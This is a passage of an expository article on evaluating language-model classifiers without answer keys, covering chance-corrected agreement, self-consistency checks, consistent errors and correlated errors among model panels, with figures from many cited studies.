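# Evaluating language-model classifiers without labelled answers: consistency checks, reasoning audits and their limits

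## Judging a classifier when no one has labelled the items

A language-model classifier sorts text into a fixed list of categories defined in a prompt. The model receives one item at a time, such as a social media post, a court ruling or a message to a chatbot, and returns one label from the list. If the prompt asks for a rationale, the model also returns a written reason for its choice. Changing the categories requires only an edit to the prompt, whereas older methods usually needed new hand-labelled examples and retraining. Researchers and companies now run these classifiers on collections that nobody will ever read.

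Evaluators usually judge a classifier by comparing its labels with an answer key, which gives the correct label for every item, and counting the mistakes. Often no key exists, so they repeat the question, ask a second model, look for contradictions, estimate the error rate statistically or inspect the rationales. Each of these methods catches some errors and misses others. To see which errors each one catches, it helps to know exactly what evaluators would have learned from a key.

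### Why the labels are missing

The obvious reasons for leaving items unlabelled are money and time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, still treats human labelling as the gold standard but describes it as costly, slow and hard to scale. For example, Anthropic drew a sample of 4,459,238 conversations with its chatbot Claude from less than two weeks of April 2025. At half a minute each, one person reading full time would need more than eighteen years to label them.

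Confidentiality can mean that no human may read the items. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic, purpose and whether they related to paid work, and nobody on the team read any of them. The team instead tested its prompts on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. This is a sensible substitute, but the test results apply to the private messages only to the extent that those messages resemble the public ones.

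Sometimes no labels exist because the categories are new. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced a scheme for describing health questions along 16 dimensions and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to apply it. With no earlier labels to compare against, two physicians reviewed the model's labels on 80 questions and rated them reasonable 97% of the time. The sample deliberately included questions on which GPT-5.2 and a second model had disagreed, and on those the physicians preferred neither model. Different labels for the same question can evidently both be reasonable, so this test is weaker than checking whether labels are correct.

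### Unrecorded labels and contested labels

A missing label can mean two different things. One is that the answer exists but nobody has recorded it. For example, a pharmacist with enough time could label every message by whether it names a prescription drug.

Chatterji and colleagues use "does ice reduce pimples?" in a prompt as an example of a message unrelated to work. A dermatologist might well say it asks for medical advice, while a magazine editor would file it under beauty. (Chatterji and colleagues avoid this problem in their own list of topics by putting health, fitness, beauty and self-care in one category.) The label is contested, meaning that competent people applying the same definition to the same message would still disagree, and more reading time would not settle it.

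A classifier's mistake can be hard to tell from a reasonable difference in judgement. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used a language model to sort real ChatGPT messages into twelve health-related intents. One author then labelled messages from 100 conversations without seeing the model's answers. Almost all the mismatches were between neighbouring intents, such as when the model chose general health information and the author chose something more specific. Some of these are surely the model's errors, but with only one human reader, we can't tell how many a second reader would have labelled as the model did.

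Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give three possible reasons for a disagreement between a model and a human coder: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. To find out how much the third matters, the three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, coded 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, and 13 language models coded the same texts from the same written rules. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts as the students did. When the team clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models, which is fairly direct evidence that the rules had caused part of the disagreement. Because the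 team had reconstructed most of the rules from published articles, and thin rules leave more room for dispute, they repeated the exercise on three papers with detailed original rules and got the same main results.

Researchers commonly handle disagreement between human raters by taking the median or majority of their ratings and treating it as the truth. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call this the "ground-truth illusion" and show how much disagreement a single median or majority rating can hide. In one of their datasets, six people rated 400 commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to code changes) from 0 to 4 on how well each described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for the description and 21% for the reason. The highest and lowest scores were at least two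 points apart on 45% and 50% of the messages, respectively.

Pooling the human ratings into a median also makes the model look better relative to people, because a median smooths out individual quirks and almost anybody will agree with it more than with a single colleague. On the disputed explanations, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each human with the median of the other five, the humans scored 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

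Readers of published work often cannot make even this check. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such labels, found that the most common method is comparison with a reference set, which 22 of the papers it covers use. Five papers did not report how far the people who made their reference labels agreed with one another.

### What an answer key would show

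Suppose that correct labels do exist and, for the moment, that someone has them. Of 1,000 messages to a chatbot, 200 truly ask for medical advice. The classifier finds 140 of these and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. Statisticians lay such counts out in a confusion matrix:

| | Truly asks for medical advice | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled medical | 140 | 80 | 220 |
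| Labelled not medical | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that belong to the category, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of items in the category that the classifier labels positive, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the share of items outside the category that it labels negative, here 720 of 800, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, here 860 of 1,000, or 86%.

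The classifier's reported prevalence of 22% is close to the true 20% only because its 80 false alarms roughly offset its 60 misses. That estimate might be good enough for someone who only wants the overall share. But if the flagged messages were sent to a nurse, 80 of them would not belong there, and 60 people with medical questions would be missed.

A classifier's false positives and false negatives need not cancel. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Chatterji's, studied conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and checked its classifiers against 194 hand-labelled ones. For the category "Expressing", in which the user voices a view or feeling and requests nothing, the classifier found 78% of the conversations that humans had given that label. But only 35% of the conversations it labelled "Expressing" had the same label from humans. It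 therefore assigned the label more than twice as often as humans did (0.78 / 0.35 ≈ 2.2).

Accuracy has a well-known weakness. A useless classifier that labels every message "not medical" would be right about 800 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 80%. If only 2% of messages were medical, it would score 98%. The acceptance gap, also called Youden's J, removes this reward for ignoring the rare category:

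acceptance gap = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the example, the gap is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6, the difference between the 70% of messages the classifier accepts among those it should accept and the 10% it accepts among those it should not. The gap is zero for the classifier that always answers "not medical", and for any other classifier whose labels carry no information about the truth. This matters when setting thresholds for agreement. When Anthropic tested its definitions on public conversations, it counted more than 80% agreement between human and model as satisfactory. How demanding that is depends on how common each category was, since a classifier that never flagged anything would already reach 80% agreement on the medical messages.

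### What is left without the key

Without the answer key, the evaluator cannot fill in the two middle columns of the table and sees only that the classifier gave one label to 220 messages and the other to 780.

Very different classifiers could have produced those totals, so the totals alone are not enough to tell them apart. They could come from the classifier just described, from a perfect classifier working on a collection in which 220 messages are medical, or from a classifier that ignores the text and flags 22% of messages at random. On the original 1,000 messages, the random classifier would on average flag 44 of the 200 medical messages and 176 of the other 800, for an accuracy of 66.8% and an acceptance gap of zero.

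The evaluator can gather more evidence by having the classifier label the same messages again, with the same wording or different wording, by having other models label them, and by asking any of the models for rationales. This evidence is plentiful and easy to collect, but it all comes from language models, and none of it establishes which labels are correct. To find out how the classifier's labels compare with the correct ones, someone has to bring in outside information, for instance by labelling a small random sample by hand.

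### Reliability and validity

Repeated labels directly measure reliability, which is whether the same item gets the same result each time. The evaluator also needs to know validity, which is whether the result is right. Both terms come from psychological testing, and Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, illustrates them with thermometers. A thermometer that reads 98.6, then 103.2, then 95.1 degrees Fahrenheit for the same healthy person cannot measure fever. Unreliability limits validity. A measure's correlation with what it is meant to track cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of at most about 0.63.

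Agreement across runs does not show that a classifier's labels are correct. If a classifier mistakes every question about a sick dog for a request for medical advice, and does so on every run, repeating the runs will never expose the error.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured repeatability and position bias separately. They had 21 language models pick the better of two answers and collected about 541,000 judgments. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs. Yet when shown each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of cases and Gemini in about 62%, whereas a judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time. High repeatability doesn't rule out such a bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself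 perfectly. It was also to be expected here, because every model ran at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so it is weak evidence that a model judges well.

Stable verdicts can even be a sign that a judge is missing relevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) scored judges both on ignoring changes that should not affect the verdict and on responding to changes that should. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first measure scored 0.319 on the second.

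### Agreement corrected for chance

Both repeated runs and comparisons between models yield a percentage of agreement, and that percentage suffers from the same weakness as accuracy. If two raters both give nearly everything the same label, they will agree nearly all the time whether or not they have read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

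Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each mark 5% of items positive and agree on 92% of them. By chance, both would say "positive" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items and "negative" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, for a total of 90.5%. Their agreement exceeds chance by 1.5 percentage points out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is about 0.16. Out of 1,000 items, each rater flags 50, but only 10 of those are the same, so they agree on one in nine of the 90 items that at least one of them flagged.

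*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares results across AI providers and reports 95.1% raw agreement. Chance alone would give 93.0%, so kappa is 0.29.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the same inflation in safety evaluation. Without an answer key, six models judged a chatbot's responses on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether the response was safe and whether it was helpful. Some responses dealt with regulated advice, such as finance, or with automated decisions about people; others dealt with violence and similarly overt harms. The paper gives raw agreement alongside Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. On the English advice and decision items, the judges agreed about helpfulness 90.1% of the time, but alpha was only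 0.19. They agreed about safety 73.8% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On the overtly harmful material, the safety figures were 92% and 0.60, so the same models could agree well beyond chance on some material.

Judges can agree on three quarters of cases and still do no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not be giving it, while the other judges leaned heavily towards "safe". In an extreme version of this pattern, five judges would answer "safe" to every item and the sixth would answer "unsafe" to every item. Ten of the fifteen pairs of judges would then agree on every item, giving a raw agreement of 67% even though no judge had distinguished between any of the responses.

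A single judge can produce the same effect. Command-A's safety labels for the advice items matched across six language versions 98.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. The labels from GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the responses, matched 100% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues list no alpha for GPT-4o-mini, as would be expected if it gave every item the same label, because alpha is undefined when labels don't vary.

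Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked samples of a model's output and judged the great majority correct. In some subsets, one of them marked everything correct, and kappa was exactly zero. When one rater gives every item the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero however often the raters agree. A zero of this kind means that the sample had too few contrasting cases to show whether the raters could tell them apart. The paper therefore reports raw agreement and a second chance-corrected measure alongside kappa. Reporting the four counts behind the percentages would be at least as useful, since readers usually need to know how many items both raters marked positive.

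Low agreement among humans also limits what a model's score can mean. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the OpenAI study, reports that the study checked its classifiers against human labels on 149 public conversations. Kappa between annotators was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer. The satisfaction labels can barely serve as an answer key, because a model that matched one annotator perfectly would still disagree with others.

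## Repeated runs and reworded inputs

The easiest check to run without an answer key is to ask the same model the same question again. If the label changes, the evaluator has a reason to look at the item, but a label that stays the same may still be wrong. Several studies have run this check on questions with known answers, and their results show how well a stable label predicts a correct one.

### How the check works

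The evaluator runs the classifier K times on each item, with the temperature above 0 so that the answers can differ, and takes the most common answer as the label. The self-consistency score is the share of the K answers that match the label. If eight of ten answers are "medical", the label is "medical" and the score is 0.8. The evaluator then sets a threshold (0.8 is a common choice), accepts the items that reach it and flags the rest.

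The evaluator can also change the input in ways that should not affect the answer, such as shuffling the options, renaming them from A, B, C to X, Y, Z, paraphrasing the question, translating it or adding irrelevant text. These changes can expose errors that reruns cannot, such as the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts.

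Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned both checks into a standard procedure for text classifiers. They run one prompt 30 times on the same items, then have a separate model write ten paraphrases of the prompt at each of several settings, from mild to extreme rewording. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run or wording as a rater and using 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold. On twelve labelling tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5, the labels were usually stable when the prompt stayed the same. But on seven of the tasks, agreement fell below 0.8 or varied widely even with fairly mild paraphrases. They estimate that a scaled-down version of the procedure costs between $3 and $150.

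Labels vary mainly because some decisions are close. A model produces a label by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and when two labels are nearly tied, a small change in wording can reverse their order. Sampling at a temperature above 0 adds randomness. Even at temperature 0, tiny numerical differences in the hardware's parallel arithmetic can change a close decision. Formatting errors can also make some labels look unstable. When Barrie and colleagues had the model sort survey answers by political issue, most of the instability disappeared once they discarded outputs that didn't follow the required format.

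Barrie and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. Other papers have relied on it more heavily. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) suggested that checking stability could be a "useful shortcut" to finding out whether a model can do the coding reliably, "without the need for a validation procedure". *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which had GPT-4 models label unhelpful patterns of thought, treated agreement among five runs as statistical evidence that the labels were reliable, even though the task is subjective.

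### Why some errors never show up

Suppose a classifier has a 60% chance of calling a certain message medical on each run. Five runs will all agree only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09), so a check that requires unanimity will usually flag the message. For a message with a 98% chance, five runs will all agree about 90% of the time.

This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so if the second message is really about a sick dog, the classifier's wrong label passes as easily as a correct one would. A wrong label that the classifier returns repeatedly is called a consistent error.

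Sampling more answers only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each label, so it doesn't solve the problem. Taking a majority vote can even make the final label less likely to be correct. If the first message is not medical either, a single run labels it correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of five runs 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 51 runs about 7% of the time.

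### How many errors pass

How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) counted consistent errors on financial questions with known answers. They drew 200 questions at random from each of four sets. Three are multiple choice and cover levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) curriculum and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, requires the model to calculate numbers from financial tables.

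GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question in its original form and in three altered versions for each kind of change that applied. There were ten kinds. Four altered the question's options or conditions: shuffling the options, renaming them, rewording the wrong ones and swapping symmetric conditions. The others were paraphrase, translation, irrelevant text, extra true context, varied instructions for reasoning, and negation. Other models wrote the altered versions and checked them. One observation is one question under one kind of change in one of six combinations of tested model, writer and checker, which made 23,170 observations. Each received a consistency score from 0 to 1 based on how well the answers to the original and altered versions agreed. With the threshold at 0.8, the counts were:

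| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Flagged | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Consistent answers are clearly more likely to be correct. The odds of an error were about eight times as high among the flagged answers as among those that passed. Keeping only the 89.7% of answers that passed cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the wrong answers are among those kept.

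About 90% of all answers passed the check, so about 90% of the errors would have passed too if consistency were unrelated to correctness. Only 60% of them did, so the check helps considerably, but it still marks more errors as reliable than as doubtful. By the paper's counts, the share of errors that passed was 48% on CFA level 1, 58% on level 2, 60% on the CMT exam and 83% on FinQA. The multiple-choice sets are the better guide to a classifier, which also has to choose from a fixed list.

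In 77.7% of the errors that passed the consistency check, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova take this as evidence of a stable preference that neither more sampling nor a stricter threshold would remove, but the figure is less informative than it seems.

 

For multiple choice, the score is one minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum. Four matching answers score 1 and a three-to-one split scores 0.59, with no possible score in between, so an answer can reach 0.8 only if all the versions agree. The versions gave identical answers in 942 cases, which is also the number of multiple-choice errors that passed. The gap between 0.59 and 1 also helps explain why raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 hardly changed the results.

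Four matching answers are also weak evidence of a fixed preference. A model that picks a particular wrong option 85% of the time will pick it in all four runs about half the time, so more runs would probably flag some of these errors. The 2,014 errors come from at most 800 questions, so one question that a model reliably gets wrong can count many times.

Negation results need to be read separately from those of the other nine tests, because negating a question should change the answer. If a model gives the same answer to "which of these is a liability?" and "which of these is not a liability?", it has probably missed the change. Passing the other nine tests does not guarantee that a model will notice it, since *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proves that how well a model ignores harmless edits places no bound on how well it notices meaningful ones, or vice versa. Negation accounts for only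 42 of the 1,213 errors that passed, so leaving it out would barely change the totals. However, consistent errors made up 6.3% of GPT 5.5's negation observations, compared with 0.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

An older study found a similar pattern in text classification, rather than exam questions. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science, with at least seven runs per text. All the runs agreed on 85.1% of the texts, and accuracy on those was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest. If the overall accuracy equals the average across tasks, 85.5%, then accuracy was about 88% on the fully consistent texts and 69% on the others. Roughly two thirds of the errors would then be on texts where every run agreed.

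### Harder questions

The check can do much worse when the model is often wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course who asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding computed the rank correlation between a question's self-consistency and whether the majority answer was correct. It was positive in all twelve comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation.

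GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, reached a consistency of 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA entries. Of those entries, 48% were wrong, only four percentage points below the 52% error rate across all its GPQA entries. The check worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt told it to reason step by step, with errors in 28% of its high-consistency entries compared with 42% overall.

These are older models, and nobody logged which versions the participants used. When Ding reran 48 of the questions on date-stamped versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini but no more accurate. Some GPQA answer keys also look doubtful, which would make a few correct answers count as errors. In a small check of newer models, with ten runs per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a consistency of 0.8 on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its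 high-consistency answers.

Because the participants wrote their own prompts, the data also provide an informal test of rewording. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. When the same options were listed in three different orders, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three on only 35% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement across repeated runs therefore came from the options' positions in the list.

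In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to measure how much agreement on wrong answers a fixed preference can explain. For each question, they estimated GPT-4.1's preferences from some batches of 50 answers, simulated independent draws from those preferences, and compared the result with a held-out batch. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Differences between batches, such as the participants' varying prompts, could account for the rest. For five open-weight models, which the team ran under fixed conditions, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The simple calculation with the sick dog is therefore a fair description of how these models come to agree on a wrong answer.

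### Larger models and reasoning

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch with repeated runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They collected 16 answers to each question from each model, 15 sampled and one at temperature 0, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

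Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of possible error. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct answer, with 0.5 as chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, which have no spread for the method to detect. Some correct answers do vary, which can push the score below chance.

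None of those models had been trained to reason at length before answering, though many current models are. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by testing two sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. For both sizes, on all five question sets, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

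Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which the model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. The errors in the two conditions were therefore partly on different questions, but when Althoubi looked only at questions that were difficult in both, the pattern held in all nine comparisons with enough data. An evaluator should therefore expect a reasoning model to make fewer errors, but each error is more likely to look reliable.

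High consistency is therefore a poor reason for choosing one classifier over another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) examined a different kind of self-consistency: how closely models' judgements of their own outputs agreed with what they had set out to produce. Models with higher agreement also repeated more physician-validated mistakes.

### Stable outputs that are wrong

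In some tasks a model can give the same answer on every run and still be almost entirely wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of statistics on gene activity in lung cancer samples and asked them to pick the 20 most promising genes from 127 borderline candidates. Each model's list was identical across all ten runs. Gemini 3's list matched the reference list completely, GPT-5.2's shared five genes with it, and Claude Opus 4.5's shared none.

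The perfect stability is unsurprising, because Riasat ran the models at temperature 0. The reference is also questionable for this task, because it ranks genes by statistical significance alone, while the prompt told the models to consider effect size too. GPT-5.2 may therefore have followed the instructions reasonably and still scored badly. The rewording test has a similar problem, because one prompt asked for a balance of the two criteria and the other put effect size first. A model that changed its list between them may have been following instructions.

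In a separate ranking task, Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. This evidence is clearer because those answers are wrong under any reading of the instructions. A few lines of code comparing the output with the table would expose errors that rerunning the model would not reveal.

Numerical scores can be stable and wrong too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 2,377 student essays several times each. One or two calls per essay were enough to make a model's scores highly repeatable, but averaging more calls did not make them as accurate as a second trained human on most of the essay sets. On Brazilian essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Averaging cannot remove harshness that is present in every call. Much of the variation that it did remove came from the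 temperature setting of 0.7.

### Choosing what to review

Self-consistency is most useful for deciding which items people should read first. In the financial data, a reviewer would find 801 errors by checking 2,378 flagged answers, compared with about 207 by checking the same number at random. For text classification, Pangakis and colleagues recommend that people review any text on which the runs disagree.

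Barrie and colleagues run their repetition procedure before anyone pays for hand labelling, because unstable labels often mean that the prompt or the categories need work. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy at classifying questions ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across prompts that meant the same thing. Disagreement between wordings reveals this sensitivity but not which wording to keep, since some of the less accurate prompts agreed with others on up to 71% of items. Stopping repeated runs once the answers settle can also save money. Ding calculated that this would have used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

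Reviewing only the flagged items leaves the error rate among the others unknown. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova therefore recommend labelling a small sample before relying on the check in a new field, to estimate how many errors the check misses. That sample has to include items for which the model gave the same answer every time.

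## Agreement between different models

Running a classifier again cannot expose a wrong label that it returns every time, but a second model might if it doesn't make the same mistake. Evaluators therefore often have several models label each item, keep the majority label, and treat the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the less reliable this measure is.

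### How a panel works

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) used a panel of three open-weight models, from Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA, to classify 17,654 comments from peer reviews of 500 machine-learning papers. One label was for comments on whether a paper supports its claims and meets scholarly standards, another was for comments on whether its contribution is valuable, and a third was for comments that fitted neither. Each model labelled every comment three times, and its most common answer became its vote. The most common vote became the panel's label. All three models agreed on 88.4% of the comments.

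Five people with machine-learning training labelled a separate set of 470 comments without seeing any model's output. The three-model panel's label matched the most common human label on 90.0% of these comments. Matches were much more common where the three models were unanimous (95.8%) than where they were not (56.5%).

Na and Kim ran a second panel, made up of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 470 comments. The two panels agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.84) more than either did with the people (0.63 and 0.69). Both panels put 75 comments in the "valuable contribution" category, while the people put 51 there. The six models evidently shared a tendency to use that category more often than the people did. This could be a shared mistake or a defensible reading of the guidelines, since the five people agreed with one another only moderately (about 0.55).

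### Independent and shared errors

The mathematical case for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and larger panels do better still. Suppose three classifiers choose between two labels and each is right on 80% of items. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

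0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and nine such classifiers would reach 98%. A unanimous label from the three classifiers would be wrong about 1.5% of the time, because all three would be right on 51.2% of items and wrong on 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each classifier's errors fall on the same items, perhaps because all three mislabel questions about sick dogs as requests for medical advice. All three are then wrong on 10% of items, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is still right on 86.9% of items, so voting keeps most of its benefit. But agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness, because a unanimous label is now wrong 13.8% of the time, about nine times as often as before. If the classifiers shared all their errors, the majority would be right on 80% of items, the same as one classifier alone.

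### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of ratings expresses this loss as a single figure. For each model, the evaluator records a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then computes the correlation between each pair of records. For k models with a mean correlation of r:

effective number of ratings = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k, but averaging correlated ones divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives. In the sick-dog example r is 0.44, so the three classifiers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so a panel with a mean correlation of 0.4 can't be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent models, however large it is. Computing r requires correct labels, so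 an evaluator without an answer key has to measure it on a similar task that has one and assume that it carries over.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The mean correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five models were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

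All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, which was 9.1% of the pairs on which all nine agreed. The panel's majority label was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

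An evaluator without an answer key, however, doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the majority was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. This is a real gain, but a small one for running nine models instead of one.

Some of the shared errors may reflect disputes about the right label. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and 36 of the 51 came from the most disputed third. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with a fixed correct answer. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a single model's wrong answers more alike.

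The effective number doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that panels of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model is wrong. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, but the fact that it is higher than predicted is a reason for caution about accepting unanimous labels without reading them.

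### The same wrong answer

When there are more than two labels, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

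More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the same company had made them. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company, while on HuggingFace, a shared company or architecture was associated with larger increases in shared errors. Models from different companies can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

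These comparisons probably overstate how much the models have in common. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than if they guessed at random. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 134 of 1,500 questions about images, all usable answers from three models agreed with each other and contradicted the key. That is about the rate of labelling errors that an earlier analysis found in the same benchmark. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so faults in the key would account for a larger share of their apparent errors. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

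Shared errors do the most harm when an evaluator uses one model's answers to grade another's. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers correct whenever it has made the same mistake. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks some of their right answers wrong.

Newer models show the same problem in law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it isn't comparable with the figures from Kim and colleagues, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

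A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above the models' average of 0.746. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong for an evaluator who can't tell which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an evaluator can't tell from the votes when a model that disagrees with most of the others is right.

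All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95% of the time, but the models were unanimous on at most a third of the questions.

### Mixing model families

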